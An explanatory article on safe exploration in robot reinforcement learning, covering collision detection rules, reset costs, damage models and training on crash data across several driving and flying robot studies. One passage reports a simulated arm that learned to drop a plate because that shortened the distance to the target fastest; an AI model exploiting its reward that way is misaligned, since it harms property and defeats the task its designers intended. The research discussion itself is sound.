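# Safe exploration in real-world robot reinforcement learning: collision recovery, human intervention and damage during self-supervised data collection

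## Why robots that gather their own training data crash

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to score higher. Engineers use it to train robots to walk, drive and fly. Much of that training takes place in simulation, but some robots do all or part of their learning in the physical world, where they hit walls, roll over and get stuck. These failures can damage the robot or other property, and a heavy enough robot can injure people. Exploration means trying actions whose outcome the robot does not yet know, in order to learn from them. Safe exploration is the attempt to do this without serious harm.

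### Reinforcement learning in one small car

*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) describes a one-tenth-scale car that learned to drive fast around an indoor track walled with duct hoses. Twenty times a second, the car's computer receives an observation of 28 numbers, which include the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 18 laser beams, the wheel speed and the rate of turn. One observation cannot show how the car is moving, so the computer uses the latest three to choose an action, which is a target speed and a steering angle. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. As in most recent work, the policy uses neural networks, here small ones with about 40,000 adjustable values, and learning means changing those values.

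Honda and colleagues set the car's reward for each step to its speed, as a fraction of 10 meters per second, minus a penalty if the step ended in a collision. The penalty is ten times the speed just before impact, on the same scale, so a crash at any speed cancels the reward from ten steps, or half a second, of driving at that speed. At 2 meters per second, for example, the car receives 0.2 per step and loses 2 for a crash. A crash reduces the total reward by more than the penalty, because the car also receives nothing while it gets clear of the wall.

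The learning algorithm tries to maximize the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. In this car, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward five seconds away counts for about 37 percent of its full value. The algorithm isn't given the correct actions, so it has to try actions, some of them bad, and compare the results.

A robot can keep crashing even as it gets better at its task. A beginner crashes out of ignorance, but a car that has already learned a good deal crashes because the fastest line passes close to the walls and the best cornering speed is just below the speed at which it crashes. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) makes the same point about a small car driving fast off road, where top performance is at the edge of the safe region.

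### What a reset costs outside a simulator

Training is usually divided into episodes. The robot acts for a set number of steps or until something ends the attempt, and then a reset returns it to a state from which it can continue. A simulator can reset a crashed car by overwriting a few variables, which puts it back on the track undamaged in almost no time.

Resetting a physical car means moving it, which takes time and doesn't repair cracked parts. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) put a small radio-controlled car back by hand after every run. A run lasted five seconds at most, so about a quarter of an hour of driving required roughly 200 manual resets.

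Robots trained in simulation can fail more often than any workshop could handle. In the *SafeExplorer* experiments (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a simulated four-legged robot trained with a standard algorithm and no safety measures fell about 37,600 times in eight million steps. If a person needed one minute to stand a real robot back up after each fall, that would take more than 600 hours, not counting repairs. The steps would take about 111 hours at the small car's pace of twenty per second.

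Researchers who train on hardware therefore stop assuming that resets take no effort. Stachowicz and Levine define their problem so that the robot gets an outside reset only after a catastrophic failure, and they treat each such reset as highly undesirable. Honda and colleagues used an automatic controller for ordinary resets, so people only had to place the car on the track and swap its batteries. This works only if the car can drive away from every collision.

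### Data that the robot labels itself

A robot that learns from camera images needs labels showing which images came before trouble. Labeling the recordings by hand is slow, so in self-supervised data collection the labels come from the robot's own sensors. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *BADGR*, sent a 17-kilogram wheeled robot around urban and off-road terrain for 42 hours under randomly varying commands. Software then computed from the sensor readings where the robot had collided, where the ground had been bumpy and how far the robot had moved. A neural network learned from these labels to predict from a camera image and a planned series of commands whether the plan would end in a collision.

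How useful such recordings are depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy learning needs data from the current policy, so the algorithm has to discard earlier recordings once the policy changes. Off-policy learning can use data gathered by any policy, including old or random ones. Because real-world data is expensive to gather, BADGR uses an off-policy method, which kept all 42 hours of random driving usable.

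The choice of algorithm also affects how often the robot crashes, since an algorithm that needs more practice has more chances to fail. Stachowicz and Levine compared two standard algorithms over 250,000 steps on a simulated off-road course with flat ground. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is on-policy, had about 2,750 failures on average, while soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy, had 287. PPO also ended up slower, at 2.6 meters per second against 5.9. The two algorithms differ in more than their use of old data, so the comparison doesn't isolate that factor, but a nearly tenfold difference in failures matters when each failure would be a rollover on a real robot.

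Another reason to use off-policy methods on physical robots is that the policy being trained often shares control of the robot. When a person or a recovery routine (an automatic controller that frees the robot after a failure) takes over, the recorded data mixes their actions with the policy's. Daneshmand and colleagues show that this biases an ordinary on-policy update, and they derive a corrected version that leaves the recovery controller's actions out of the policy update. Off-policy methods can use data collected while a person or recovery routine was in control, but their designers still have to decide how to count that time.

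### The collision dilemma

A robot that labels its own data can apply the label "collision" only to collisions that have happened. In the BADGR paper, Kahn and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot learns only about events it has experienced and can measure, and that experiencing these events, including collisions, is acceptable.

The 2017 paper by Kahn and colleagues had already described the problem behind that assumption. A robot learns what an action leads to by carrying it out, so it must have some collisions to learn from experience how to avoid them, and these may be the very events the training was meant to prevent. Careful driving alone does not help much, because if the robot never hits anything, its recordings contain only one kind of outcome. A network could then fit them perfectly by always predicting "no collision", even when the robot is about to hit a wall.

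Simulated crashes can fill part of the gap, to the extent that the simulator resembles the real vehicle. According to Honda and colleagues, it often does not at high speed, because tire slip, suspension and motor delays are hard to model.

The collisions a robot needs for learning do not have to be hard, though. Kahn and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the robot should move slowly wherever its predictions are uncertain, so that its early collisions are gentle, and speed up as it becomes confident. In their tests with a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, a pilot prevented some collisions by taking over when a crash was imminent, and the algorithm recorded each takeover as a collision. This protected the drone but required a person's constant attention.

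### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A robot can crash often while learning and still end up with a policy that rarely crashes, and the reverse can also happen. Stachowicz and Levine observe that many existing approaches to safety consider only the end of training.

A simulated drone gives a clear example of safe practice that produced an unsafe pilot. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained policies to fly a figure eight within limits on position, speed and tilt. Some of the policies learned behind a safety filter, a separate controller that checks each action and replaces those it judges unsafe. With the filter on, episodes that began only from states the filter could certify as safe, and a penalty for each correction, 0.22 percent of training steps broke a limit. Without any of these measures the figure was 82.8 percent.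 (That second number needs some care. The researchers had set the position limits slightly tighter than the figure eight itself, so a drone that followed the path faithfully would leave them, and leaving them was not a crash.)

When the researchers then switched the filter off, every policy broke the limits. One policy's score fell from 214 out of a possible 250 to 31. It had learned to fly while a controller corrected its mistakes, so it still made them. In *Learn With Imagination*, Zhao, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) describe this as a general weakness of safety filters, which override unsafe actions and so keep the policy from learning to avoid them. A penalty ten times heavier kept the drone's score at about 211 after the filter was removed, but some violations remained. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on permanently, in which case the policy and filter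 should be judged together.

In the simulated tests of *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), methods that learn without a predictive model of their surroundings struggled to stay within safety limits during training, regardless of how safe their final policies were. The paper's method, which uses such a model, broke a speed limit in fewer than two of 100 training episodes in one test.

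Two policies can perform equally well after training even if one crashed more while learning, so tests of only the finished policies can miss the difference. In 2017, Kahn and colleagues trained a small car with and without the caution described above. Both versions eventually completed almost 70 percent of runs without a collision, but the cautious one had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 meters per second during training. Each figure comes from only two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

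Honda and colleagues let their car hit the hoses any number of times during training, provided that it can drive on. But in the main test of the finished policy, the first collision ends the run, because any collision in deployment is a failure.

### Two senses of safe exploration

Researchers use "safe exploration" for two different goals. In the strict sense, the robot never breaks a stated constraint during training, so every intermediate policy has to satisfy the constraint, as well as the final one. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, write the constraint as a function h of the robot's state, which must stay at or below zero at every step. For a car that must stay at least ten centimeters from any wall, h might be ten centimeters minus the distance to the nearest wall.

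A robot can satisfy a safety constraint now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. A car moving at 3 meters per second toward a wall 20 centimeters away has not yet hit it, but may have no action left that prevents a collision. Yang and colleagues therefore confine the robot to a "feasible zone", a set of states and actions from which it can satisfy the constraint indefinitely. To find this zone, the robot needs some advance knowledge of what its actions might do. The knowledge can be as rough as a range of possible next states for each action, but every state in the range must then be safe. As the robot gathers data inside the zone, the ranges narrow and the zone can grow. Yang and colleagues consider safe exploration almost impossible without any such knowledge, because the robot could discover which actions are dangerous only by trying them. Their algorithm broke no constraints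 in tests on classic control tasks, but these are far simpler than driving from camera images.

In the weaker sense, safe exploration means fewer or milder failures. Daneshmand and colleagues adopt this sense. They argue that nobody can guarantee safety at every step without prior knowledge of how the robot moves, so the realistic target is as few falls as possible. A robot that often bumps into things at walking pace may do less damage than one that crashes once at full speed, so a count of crashes means little without their speeds.

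Most work on real robots that learn to drive aims at this weaker goal. Stachowicz and Levine say they do not offer a true safety constraint, which they think a full-size autonomous vehicle would need. They argue that a real guarantee over rough ground would force the car to drive very conservatively. One exception, cited by Honda and colleagues, is work by Evans and colleagues, who trained a real small car under a supervising controller meant to guarantee its safety. Researchers usually use a light vehicle in a place where a bump does little harm, and their results do not show that the same amount of crashing would be tolerable in a heavier machine or near people.

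Under the weaker goal, failures keep happening, so what the robot does after each one matters. BADGR is typical. When its laser scanner or motion sensor detects that it has hit something or is stuck, the robot backs up, turns and carries on, unless it has flipped over and a person has to set it upright. The event later becomes a labeled example for the neural network. The remaining step is to make the next failure less likely. BADGR's random driving did not do this because the commands took no account of the robot's earlier experience. Its designers suggested that policies that are cautious in unfamiliar places would need fewer rescues.

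## What counts as a collision and what counts as damage

A robot's software has to detect a collision before the robot can back away from it. The software records a collision when sensor readings meet a set condition. Each research team picks its own condition, so one team's robot may record a collision that another team's robot would not.

### How robots detect collisions

BADGR uses two rules for identifying collisions, one for each kind of terrain. In urban areas, the software records a collision when the LIDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser beams, detects an obstacle close to the robot, even if the robot hasn't touched it. Kahn and colleagues chose this rule to avoid damaging property. Of BADGR's 42 hours of training data, 34 came from urban areas, so in most of the data "collision" means roughly that the robot got too close to an obstacle.

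Off road, the LIDAR rule gives too many false alarms, because tall grass reflects the laser much as a wall does, even though the robot can drive through a lot of it. Kahn and colleagues therefore switched to the robot's inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, and had the software record a collision when both suddenly drop. The robot shakes constantly as it drives over rough ground, and the shaking stops when a tree stops the robot. This rule probably makes errors too. It might record a false collision when the robot rolls from rough ground onto a smooth path, and it might miss light contact that doesn't slow the robot.

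The confusion about grass also affects driving. In off-road tests, Kahn and colleagues compared BADGR with a controller that steered around anything the LIDAR detected. This controller almost never crashed, but in tall grass it sometimes turned the robot in a full circle, found no open path and stopped. Another controller, which treated all grass as harmless and drove straight at the goal, sometimes got the robot stuck on thick patches. BADGR had learned from experience that some tall grass is passable, and it reached the goal in almost every run.

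A LIDAR can also miss real obstacles. Much of a laser beam passes through clean glass, and BADGR's scanner measures only one horizontal slice of the scene, so it misses any object entirely above or below that slice. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, found a related weakness in distances estimated from camera images. In a corridor with a glass door, a drone that steered by such estimates flew 3.1 meters on average before its run ended, while a drone that had learned from its own crashes, some of them into glass, flew 27.9 meters.

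Honda and colleagues also use laser distances, but their rule is stricter. The software builds a small map of the occupied space around the car and records a collision when the car's own position is occupied for three steps in a row, or 0.15 seconds. This prevents a single stray reading from counting as a collision, but it also excludes taps that end sooner.

Other robots detect the impact itself. In their 2017 study of uncertainty, Kahn and colleagues mounted limit switches, which close when pressed, on the front of a small car and let it hit obstacles at full speed. These switches are hard to trigger by mistake, but they may not register a scrape along the car's side.

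*Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017), from the same Berkeley group, describes a small car trained in the hallways of a university building. The car detected collisions with an inertial sensor and a wheel encoder, which measures how fast the wheels turn. An encoder can show that the wheels have stopped even though the motor is powered, which helps when the car comes to rest against a wall too gently to cause a clear jolt. It helps less on a slippery floor, where the wheels can keep spinning while the car stands still.

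*FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023) taught a one-tenth-scale car to race around indoor and outdoor courses. Wheel slip was a problem, so indoors the system tracked the car's position with a special camera instead of its wheels. The camera pointed upward so that collisions would disturb the tracking less. The software declares the car stuck if it has moved less than 0.5 meters in the past three seconds. The slowest speed the policy can request is 0.5 meters per second, so a car that is free to move should cover about 1.5 meters in that time, and false alarms should be rare.

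FastRLAP's software records a collision when the car's lateral acceleration passes a threshold. Fast cornering also produces lateral acceleration, so a low threshold would count hard turns as collisions, while a high one would miss gentle bumps. If "lateral" has its usual meaning of sideways, a square head-on hit could also go undetected until the software classed the car as stuck. The paper's list of settings includes the penalties for colliding and getting stuck but not the acceleration threshold, which makes its collision counts hard to compare with those from other studies.

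### Contact, collision and harm

This section distinguishes six events. Contact means the robot touches something. A collision, in these studies, is whatever the detection rule records. A robot is stuck when it cannot make progress. Damage to the robot means one of its parts breaks or works less well, and damage to property means the same for something in its surroundings. The sixth event, injury to people, is the most serious.

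Contact, collisions and getting stuck often occur separately. BADGR can record a collision in urban environments without contact. The 2017 uncertainty study counted pilot takeovers as collisions, so its quadrotor could also record one without touching anything. A robot pushing through tall grass touches it constantly without colliding in any useful sense. In one of FastRLAP's simulated courses, a robot could get stuck in mud without hitting anything.

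A collision count is a poor guide to how much damage the robot has suffered. Gandhi and colleagues crashed their drone 11,500 times in about 40 hours of flight. A protective hull kept the impacts away from the rotors, and the researchers called the cost of catastrophic failures negligible because hulls are cheap and easy to replace. In real off-road tests, Stachowicz and Levine recorded four failures while a small car trained with a standard algorithm and two with their own, more cautious one. Two of the standard algorithm's failures, and none of the cautious one's, happened above 2 meters per second, where the researchers thought a crash could damage the car. A single fast crash by the car could have cost more to repair than a great many of the drone's crashes.

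The same problem arises with property, since the software could record the same event whether a bump leaves a duct hose unmarked or cracks a glass panel. None of the detection rules above distinguishes a person's leg from a chair leg. Kahn and colleagues tested BADGR only in static environments, without pedestrians or moving cars, so the results can't show how often a robot exploring this way would hit someone.

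### Impact speed and energy

A simple improvement on a bare count is to record the speed of each impact. The kinetic energy of a moving robot is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

BADGR's 17-kilogram robot has 8.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 meter per second and 34 joules at 2 meters per second, the same as if it were dropped from about 5 and 20 centimeters. Because doubling the speed quadruples the energy, a fast, light robot can hit with more energy than a slow, heavy one. For example, a 3-kilogram car at 3.5 meters per second would have about 18 joules, roughly twice as much as BADGR's robot at 1 meter per second.

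Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so speed limits reduce it sharply. FastRLAP's car could mechanically reach nearly 30 meters per second, but Stachowicz and colleagues capped it at 3.5 meters per second indoors and 4.5 outdoors for safety. The indoor cap reduces the maximum impact energy by a factor of about 70.

The harm also depends on how abruptly the robot stops. The average force of an impact is the robot's kinetic energy divided by the stopping distance. If BADGR's robot hits a brick wall at 2 meters per second and stops within 1 centimeter, the average force is 3,400 newtons. If it hits a soft barrier at the same speed and stops within 10 centimeters, the average force is 340 newtons. FastRLAP partly accounts for this because its collision penalty grows with the car's measured acceleration, which is lower when the car hits a soft obstacle than a hard one at the same speed.

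The angle of impact also matters. If a robot driving at 2 meters per second hits a wall at 30 degrees to the wall's surface, it approaches the wall at only 1 meter per second, and only a quarter of its kinetic energy comes from that motion. Recording only the robot's speed would make this scrape look the same as a head-on crash.

Researchers also use different speed thresholds to identify the more worrying crashes. In the 2017 uncertainty study, Kahn and colleagues compared how many crashes occurred above 0.6 meters per second, while Stachowicz and Levine used a threshold of 2 meters per second. Both studies used one-tenth-scale cars, but for cars of equal mass, the higher speed means about 11 times as much kinetic energy. Neither paper's main text reports a measured speed at which damage begins, so both thresholds are best read as judgments.

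Some kinds of harm have little to do with impact speed. A car can roll over without hitting an obstacle. In Stachowicz and Levine's simulator, bumpy ground or aggressive steering at high speed could flip the car. The Berkeley hallway car flipped about every half hour although it drove at only 1.2 meters per second. Wear can also build up over hundreds of bumps that wouldn't look serious individually. Damage also depends on what the robot hits, since an impact of 8.5 joules can easily break a wineglass but will do little to a brick wall.

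### Damage as a quantity

*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of damage to two existing robot simulators. Its robots mostly use arms to do household tasks, so the work is only a comparison for driving and flying robots, but it deals directly with fragile surroundings. Each tracked object, including the robot, starts with a "health" of 100, which falls as the object is damaged and reaches zero when it is completely broken. An object with several rigid parts has the health of its most damaged part.

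To calculate mechanical damage, the software looks at the contact forces on each part at every step of the simulation. It splits each force into a component along the direction in which the part is accelerating and a component at right angles to that. The sum of the first components, F∥, is large when something hits the part or the part hits the floor. The sum of the others, F⊥, is large when something squeezes the part or pushes it against a fixed surface. The software then computes

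load = αF∥ + βF⊥

damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

where α and β set how sensitive the part is to impacts and to steady pressure, and Λ sets how fast it loses health once the load passes the threshold. Similar formulas cover heat and liquids.

The settings make some objects far more fragile than others. A wineglass has a threshold of 15 and a Λ of 100, so an impact load of 16 destroys it in one step. A microwave has a threshold of 100 and a Λ of 1, so a load of 101 removes one point of its health. Loads below the threshold cause no damage however often they occur, so the model leaves out the slow wear from light bumps.

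The robot's default settings would also work badly for a crashing car. The threshold is 70 and α is 0.01, so the robot loses health only when an impact force exceeds 7,000. If the units are newtons, as is usual in simulators, a steady 3,400-newton impact like the one against the brick wall would leave the robot at full health. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that users have to set these values for each object and that the formulas only approximate real damage.

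The health scores measure damage that an ordinary success rate leaves out. NVIDIA's GR00T, a general-purpose model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions, opened a simulated microwave door in 92 percent of trials, but it did so without damaging anything in only 4 percent.

Balaji and colleagues then used damage in reinforcement learning by subtracting a penalty proportional to it from the reward. They measured how often the trained robot completed its task with every object's health still above 95:

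| Simulated task | Without damage penalty | With damage penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Putting a cereal box on a shelf near fragile objects | 13% | 33% |
| Moving a cup of water | 20% | 100% |
| Putting down a plate | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

In the plate task, the robot started with the plate above the counter and earned more reward as the plate got closer to the target. Without a damage penalty, it learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to shorten the distance. It learned to put the plate down gently when trained with the penalty.

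These are large gains on two of the three tasks, but the same damage model was used to train and score the robots, so the gains show that the robots learned to avoid what the model classifies as damage. The percentages also describe the finished policies and don't include breakages during training.

A small test on a real arm gives some evidence that the model captures real harm. It compared two policies that had learned by imitating human demonstrations in simulation, without reinforcement learning. One learned only from demonstrations in which no object's health fell below 95, and the other from demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing the health scores. Each policy had 20 trials, split between shelving a box and pouring water. The first behaved unsafely in 15 percent of its trials and the second in 75 percent, though their overall completion rates were similar (75 and 70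 percent).

Real objects have no health score, so the researchers judged these trials by visible signs such as toppled fragile objects or water on a laptop. A robot training on hardware would have the same problem, because its inertial sensor can detect a jolt but not whether the wall has cracked.

### What the driving and flying studies report about damage

The papers on real driving and flying robots discussed above contain only scattered remarks about damage.

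| Study | Collisions or failures reported for the real robot | Remarks on damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn and colleagues, uncertainty study | Crashes by speed | Low-speed collisions are unlikely to damage the vehicle |
| Kahn and colleagues, hallway car | A flip about every 30 minutes | None |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 11,500 collisions | Hulls are cheap and easy to replace |
| Kahn and colleagues, BADGR | No total | The urban LIDAR rule is meant to protect property |
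| Stachowicz and colleagues | 82, 135 and 126 collisions in three indoor training runs | Larger vehicles could seriously damage themselves |
| Stachowicz and Levine | Four failures with the standard algorithm, two with their own | Failures above 2 meters per second could damage the car |
| Honda and colleagues | No total for training | Automatic recovery assumes an undamaged car and track |

None of the seven main texts reports the number of repairs, broken parts or damaged objects, and none mentions an injury. The researchers may have left repairs out, so this doesn't show that nothing broke.

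Three of the papers contain indirect evidence about damage. Honda and colleagues mention no manual work beyond placing the car and swapping batteries. Stachowicz and colleagues say that FastRLAP's training needed no human intervention. The hallway car needed people only after it flipped. Taken literally, these statements rule out repairs in the middle of training, but not scuffed walls, loosened parts or repairs between runs.

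Gandhi and colleagues don't say how many of the drone's hulls they replaced, but even if only one crash in a hundred had broken a hull, they would have needed 115 replacements.

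## Crashes as training data

The case for letting a robot crash while it learns assumes that recordings of failures contain information that recordings of safe driving lack, that the robot can label the failures with its own sensors, and that each failure does little harm. If all three assumptions are true, a robot that is careful during training gives up useful data for no good reason. The evidence that robots learn from examples of danger is good, but the evidence that those examples must come from real collisions is much weaker. The assumptions about labels and harm hold only for some robots.

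### The argument for negative data

Gandhi and colleagues argued in 2017 that negative data, meaning recordings of what a robot should not do, would fill a gap in the data used to train drones. A common way to train a drone is to have a neural network imitate a skilled pilot. Skilled pilots don't fly into avoidable obstacles, so their recordings contain almost no examples of the moments before a crash. When the trained drone makes small errors and drifts toward a wall, it faces a situation that its training examples don't cover.

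A simulator could supply crash data without breaking anything. Gandhi and colleagues crashed a real drone instead because they doubted that simulation would be enough. They thought simulated images differed from real ones much more in a cluttered room than in an empty corridor.

### The drone that crashed 11,500 times

The drone was a cheap hobby model. It flew straight in a random direction until it hit something. It then returned to its starting point, using software that tracked its position from camera images, and set off in another random direction. This continued until a collision left the drone unable to recover or the researchers moved it to a new place. Across 20 indoor environments, it collided about once every 12.5 seconds of flight.

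Gandhi and colleagues flew their drone in random straight lines to avoid bias in the crash data. A pilot told to crash would choose obstacles that come to mind easily, and a drone that navigated by building a map would crash only where its map was wrong.

Software used the drone's accelerometer data to find the moment of each impact and cut the recording there. It labeled the first images of each flight safe and the last ones unsafe, and discarded those in the middle, where the right label is less clear. A network already trained to recognize objects in ordinary photographs then learned to estimate, from a single image, the probability that flying straight ahead was safe.

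The researchers collected crash data in two rounds, first from random flights and then from flights steered by the partly trained network. A partly trained drone crashes less often, but each crash shows a mistake it still makes.

A network that predicts only whether it is safe to go straight can still be used to steer a drone. The software runs the network on the whole camera image, the left part and the right part, and treats the three outputs as the probabilities that it is safe to go straight, left and right. If the probability for straight ahead is above a threshold, the drone flies forward and turns toward the safer side at a rate proportional to the difference between the right and left probabilities. With 0.8 for right and 0.3 for left, for example, it curves to the right. Below the threshold, the drone stops and rotates toward the safer side until the network predicts that the way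 ahead is clear.

Gandhi and colleagues compared this policy with three alternatives, flying each one five times at six sites. One flew straight in the best available direction, another steered by distances that a network had estimated from the camera image, and the third was a human pilot who saw only the camera image. The table gives the average distance in meters flown before a run ended, usually in a collision.

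| Test site | Straight line | Estimated distances | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor with glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (also used in training) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance (also used in training) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Narrow hallway | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Narrow hallway with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
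| Hall with right-angle turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The crash-trained policy flew about two to nine times as far as the one that used estimated distances. It also flew farther than the human pilots in the two narrow hallways, although the pilots did much better everywhere else.

These results show that a drone can learn to fly from its own crashes, but they don't show that the crashes were necessary. The policy that used estimated distances also had different training images, labels and steering rules, any of which could explain the gap in performance. A fairer test would have trained the same network on images from flights that stopped just short of the obstacle. Ackerman wrote in *Drone Uses AI and 11,500 Crashes to Learn How to Fly* that he didn't know whether crashing works better than learning without crashes.

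### Predicting collisions from planned actions

The drone's network evaluates an image without taking the drone's next action as input. This is a limitation because the danger of a wall two meters ahead depends on whether the robot drives straight on or turns. The Berkeley hallway car, also from 2017, used a network that takes the planned actions into account.

Kahn and colleagues' framework, the generalized computation graph, treats several standard learning algorithms as versions of one design, in which the engineer chooses what the network predicts and how many steps ahead. For the car, they chose to predict collisions. The network takes the last four camera images and a planned sequence of steering angles, and outputs the probability that the car will have collided by each step of the plan.

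To drive, the software generates many random steering sequences, and the network predicts the collision probabilities for each. The software picks the sequence with the lowest total, applies only its first steering angle, and then repeats the process with new images. In the real hallway, each sequence had 12 steps and covered 3.6 meters.

The usual alternative to predicting collisions is to predict the total future reward, as the standard algorithm Q-learning does. The car's reward was its speed, so this total is roughly the distance it will travel before it crashes. Kahn and colleagues compared the two in simulation, and the car learned faster and drove better when it predicted collisions.

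The reason lies in how training corrects the network's errors. Leaving out some details, the two error measures for a plan of H steps are

reward error = (Σ r − Σ r̂)²

collision error = −Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

where the sums run over the H steps. Here r is the actual reward at a step and r̂ the predicted one, y is 1 if the car has collided by that step and 0 if it hasn't, and ŷ is the predicted probability of a collision by then.

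The simulated car drove at a fixed 2 meters per second, so its reward at each step was 2, or 0 in a collision. Both networks therefore learned from a yes-or-no signal, but the reward network's error compares only the totals. If the car hits a wall at step 10 of a 16-step plan, the reward network learns that the total was lower than on a clear run, though its predictions for individual steps can be wrong as long as the errors cancel. The collision network gets 16 separate labels, nine for "not yet" and seven for "collided", so it also learns when the crash happened.

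The car learned faster when the collision error used logarithms, which heavily penalize confident wrong predictions, than when it used squared errors on the same collision labels. The collision network also did well without bootstrapping, whereas the reward network failed to learn without it. Bootstrapping uses a network's own estimates to fill in rewards beyond the end of the plan, and errors in those estimates can feed back into training.

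In simulation, the finished collision-predicting policy performed 50 percent better than the closest competitor, a version of double Q-learning. The results from the real car, after four hours of training data, look more dramatic:

| Distance before a crash (m) | Random driving | Double Q-learning | Collision prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 3.4 | 7.2 | 52.4 |
| Median | 2.8 | 6.1 | 29.3 |
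| Longest | 8.0 | 21.5 | 197.0 |

The sevenfold gap in the means probably overstates the benefit of predicting collisions. Kahn and colleagues trained double Q-learning on data that the collision-predicting car had gathered, so both algorithms had the same data, but double Q-learning never got to try its own policy and correct its mistakes. A few long runs also raised the mean for collision prediction well above the median. The car trained and drove on the same floor of one building, so the test gives little evidence about performance elsewhere.

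Crash data also gets harder to collect as a robot improves. At 1.2 meters per second, the random policy crashed about every three seconds, while the trained one drove for about 44 seconds on average. A robot that learns from its own failures therefore gets many examples early in training and few later, when it still needs them to correct its remaining mistakes.

### BADGR's 42 hours of random driving

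BADGR applied the same approach outdoors and added predictions about the ground. To make the random driving varied enough to be useful, Kahn and colleagues used a random walk, in which each command stayed close to the one before, so the robot made long turns and held its speed for a while. If each command had been chosen independently, left and right turns would mostly have cancelled and the robot would have driven roughly straight.

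The software labeled each day's recordings afterward, producing about 720,000 data points in all. For each step of a plan, the network learned to predict whether the robot would collide, whether the ride would be bumpy, and where the robot would be.

Each planned step gets separate penalties for collision, heading away from the goal and bumpiness. If the network predicts a collision, the software sets all three to their maximum, so a smooth or direct route can't make up for a crash. The planner scores many variations on its previous plan and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower penalties. The robot carries out the first action, and then the planner repeats the process.

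In the urban test, BADGR and a controller that steered by LIDAR both reached the goal in all 25 runs, while a robot that drove straight at the goal reached it in five. Learning from collisions therefore let a robot with only a camera avoid obstacles as well as one with a laser scanner. BADGR also drove more smoothly than the LIDAR controller, with an average bumpiness score of 8.7 against 13.3, because it had learned to prefer paved paths.

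Learning from collisions made more difference off road. BADGR could cross some tall grass that stopped the LIDAR controller, and it reached the goal 1.2 times faster on average.

Kahn and colleagues also trained the network on data from one area and tested it in another, where every run ended in a collision. The robot then gathered three more hours of data in the new area, and after retraining it succeeded every time. A network trained on only those three hours failed in most runs, so the older data helped even though it wasn't enough on its own.

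This result suggests that a robot may need a new round of collisions whenever it moves to a different kind of place. More varied data might reduce the problem. After training on all 42 hours, BADGR drove successfully in three places it had never seen, including a forest.

### Near misses instead of crashes

None of these studies compared crashes with near misses. Every image in the drone's training data was taken before the impact. The software used the impact only as a time to count back from, so any other reliable sign that the drone was approaching an obstacle should serve the same purpose. BADGR already used such a sign in its urban data, where the LIDAR recorded a "collision" when an obstacle was merely close.

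In *DroNet*, Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) agreed with Gandhi and colleagues that a drone needs images of imminent collisions. But they wanted their drone to fly along city streets, where using it to gather such images would endanger pedestrians and vehicles. Instead, they mounted a camera on a bicycle, rode toward obstacles and stopped very close to them. They collected about 32,000 images in 137 sequences and labeled them by hand.

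They also tried the crash-trained drone's steering rule with a network trained on the bicycle images. In an indoor corridor, the drone flew 31 meters on average before it stopped or collided, compared with 5 meters when it flew straight. This shows that the steering rule can work without any crashes in the training data. It doesn't show which data is better, because the corridor and the drone differed from those in the 2017 tests.

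Near misses can be labeled with distance sensors, which avoids slow labeling by hand. Kouris and Bouganis collected a dataset, published by Imperial College London, using a drone with three pairs of ultrasonic and infrared distance sensors, one pair pointing ahead and the others 30 degrees to each side. The drone flew in straight lines, much as the crashing drone had, but stopped when the forward sensors showed that it had only just enough room to brake. The sensors then helped it choose a clear direction for the next flight. The corridor part of the dataset has 288 flights and about 54,600 images, each labeled with the distance to the nearest obstacle in all three directions.

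The survey *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) reports that the policy trained on distances measured without crashing flew 1.7 times as long without a collision as the policy trained on crashes. This is the most direct comparison between the two approaches. One likely reason for the difference is that three measured distances per image give the network more information than a single "safe" or "unsafe" label.

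Contact still matters when distance readings can't show whether a robot can get through. A sensor can measure how far away a patch of tall grass is, but BADGR had to push into grass to learn which patches it could drive through. Contact also matters for obstacles that the distance sensors miss. But a robot with good distance sensors seems to gain little from hitting ordinary walls and furniture.

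### When failures make a policy worse

Failure data can also do harm if the learning algorithm treats it like any other data. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, trained policies for a simulated wheeled robot from recordings alone. Nine-tenths of the 200,000 recorded steps came from successful runs and one-tenth from runs that ended in a collision. They used the same algorithm in three ways:

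| How the algorithm used the recordings | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that ended in a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful runs only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Both kinds, mixed together | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Both kinds, but copying actions only from successes | 85.3% | 10.9% |

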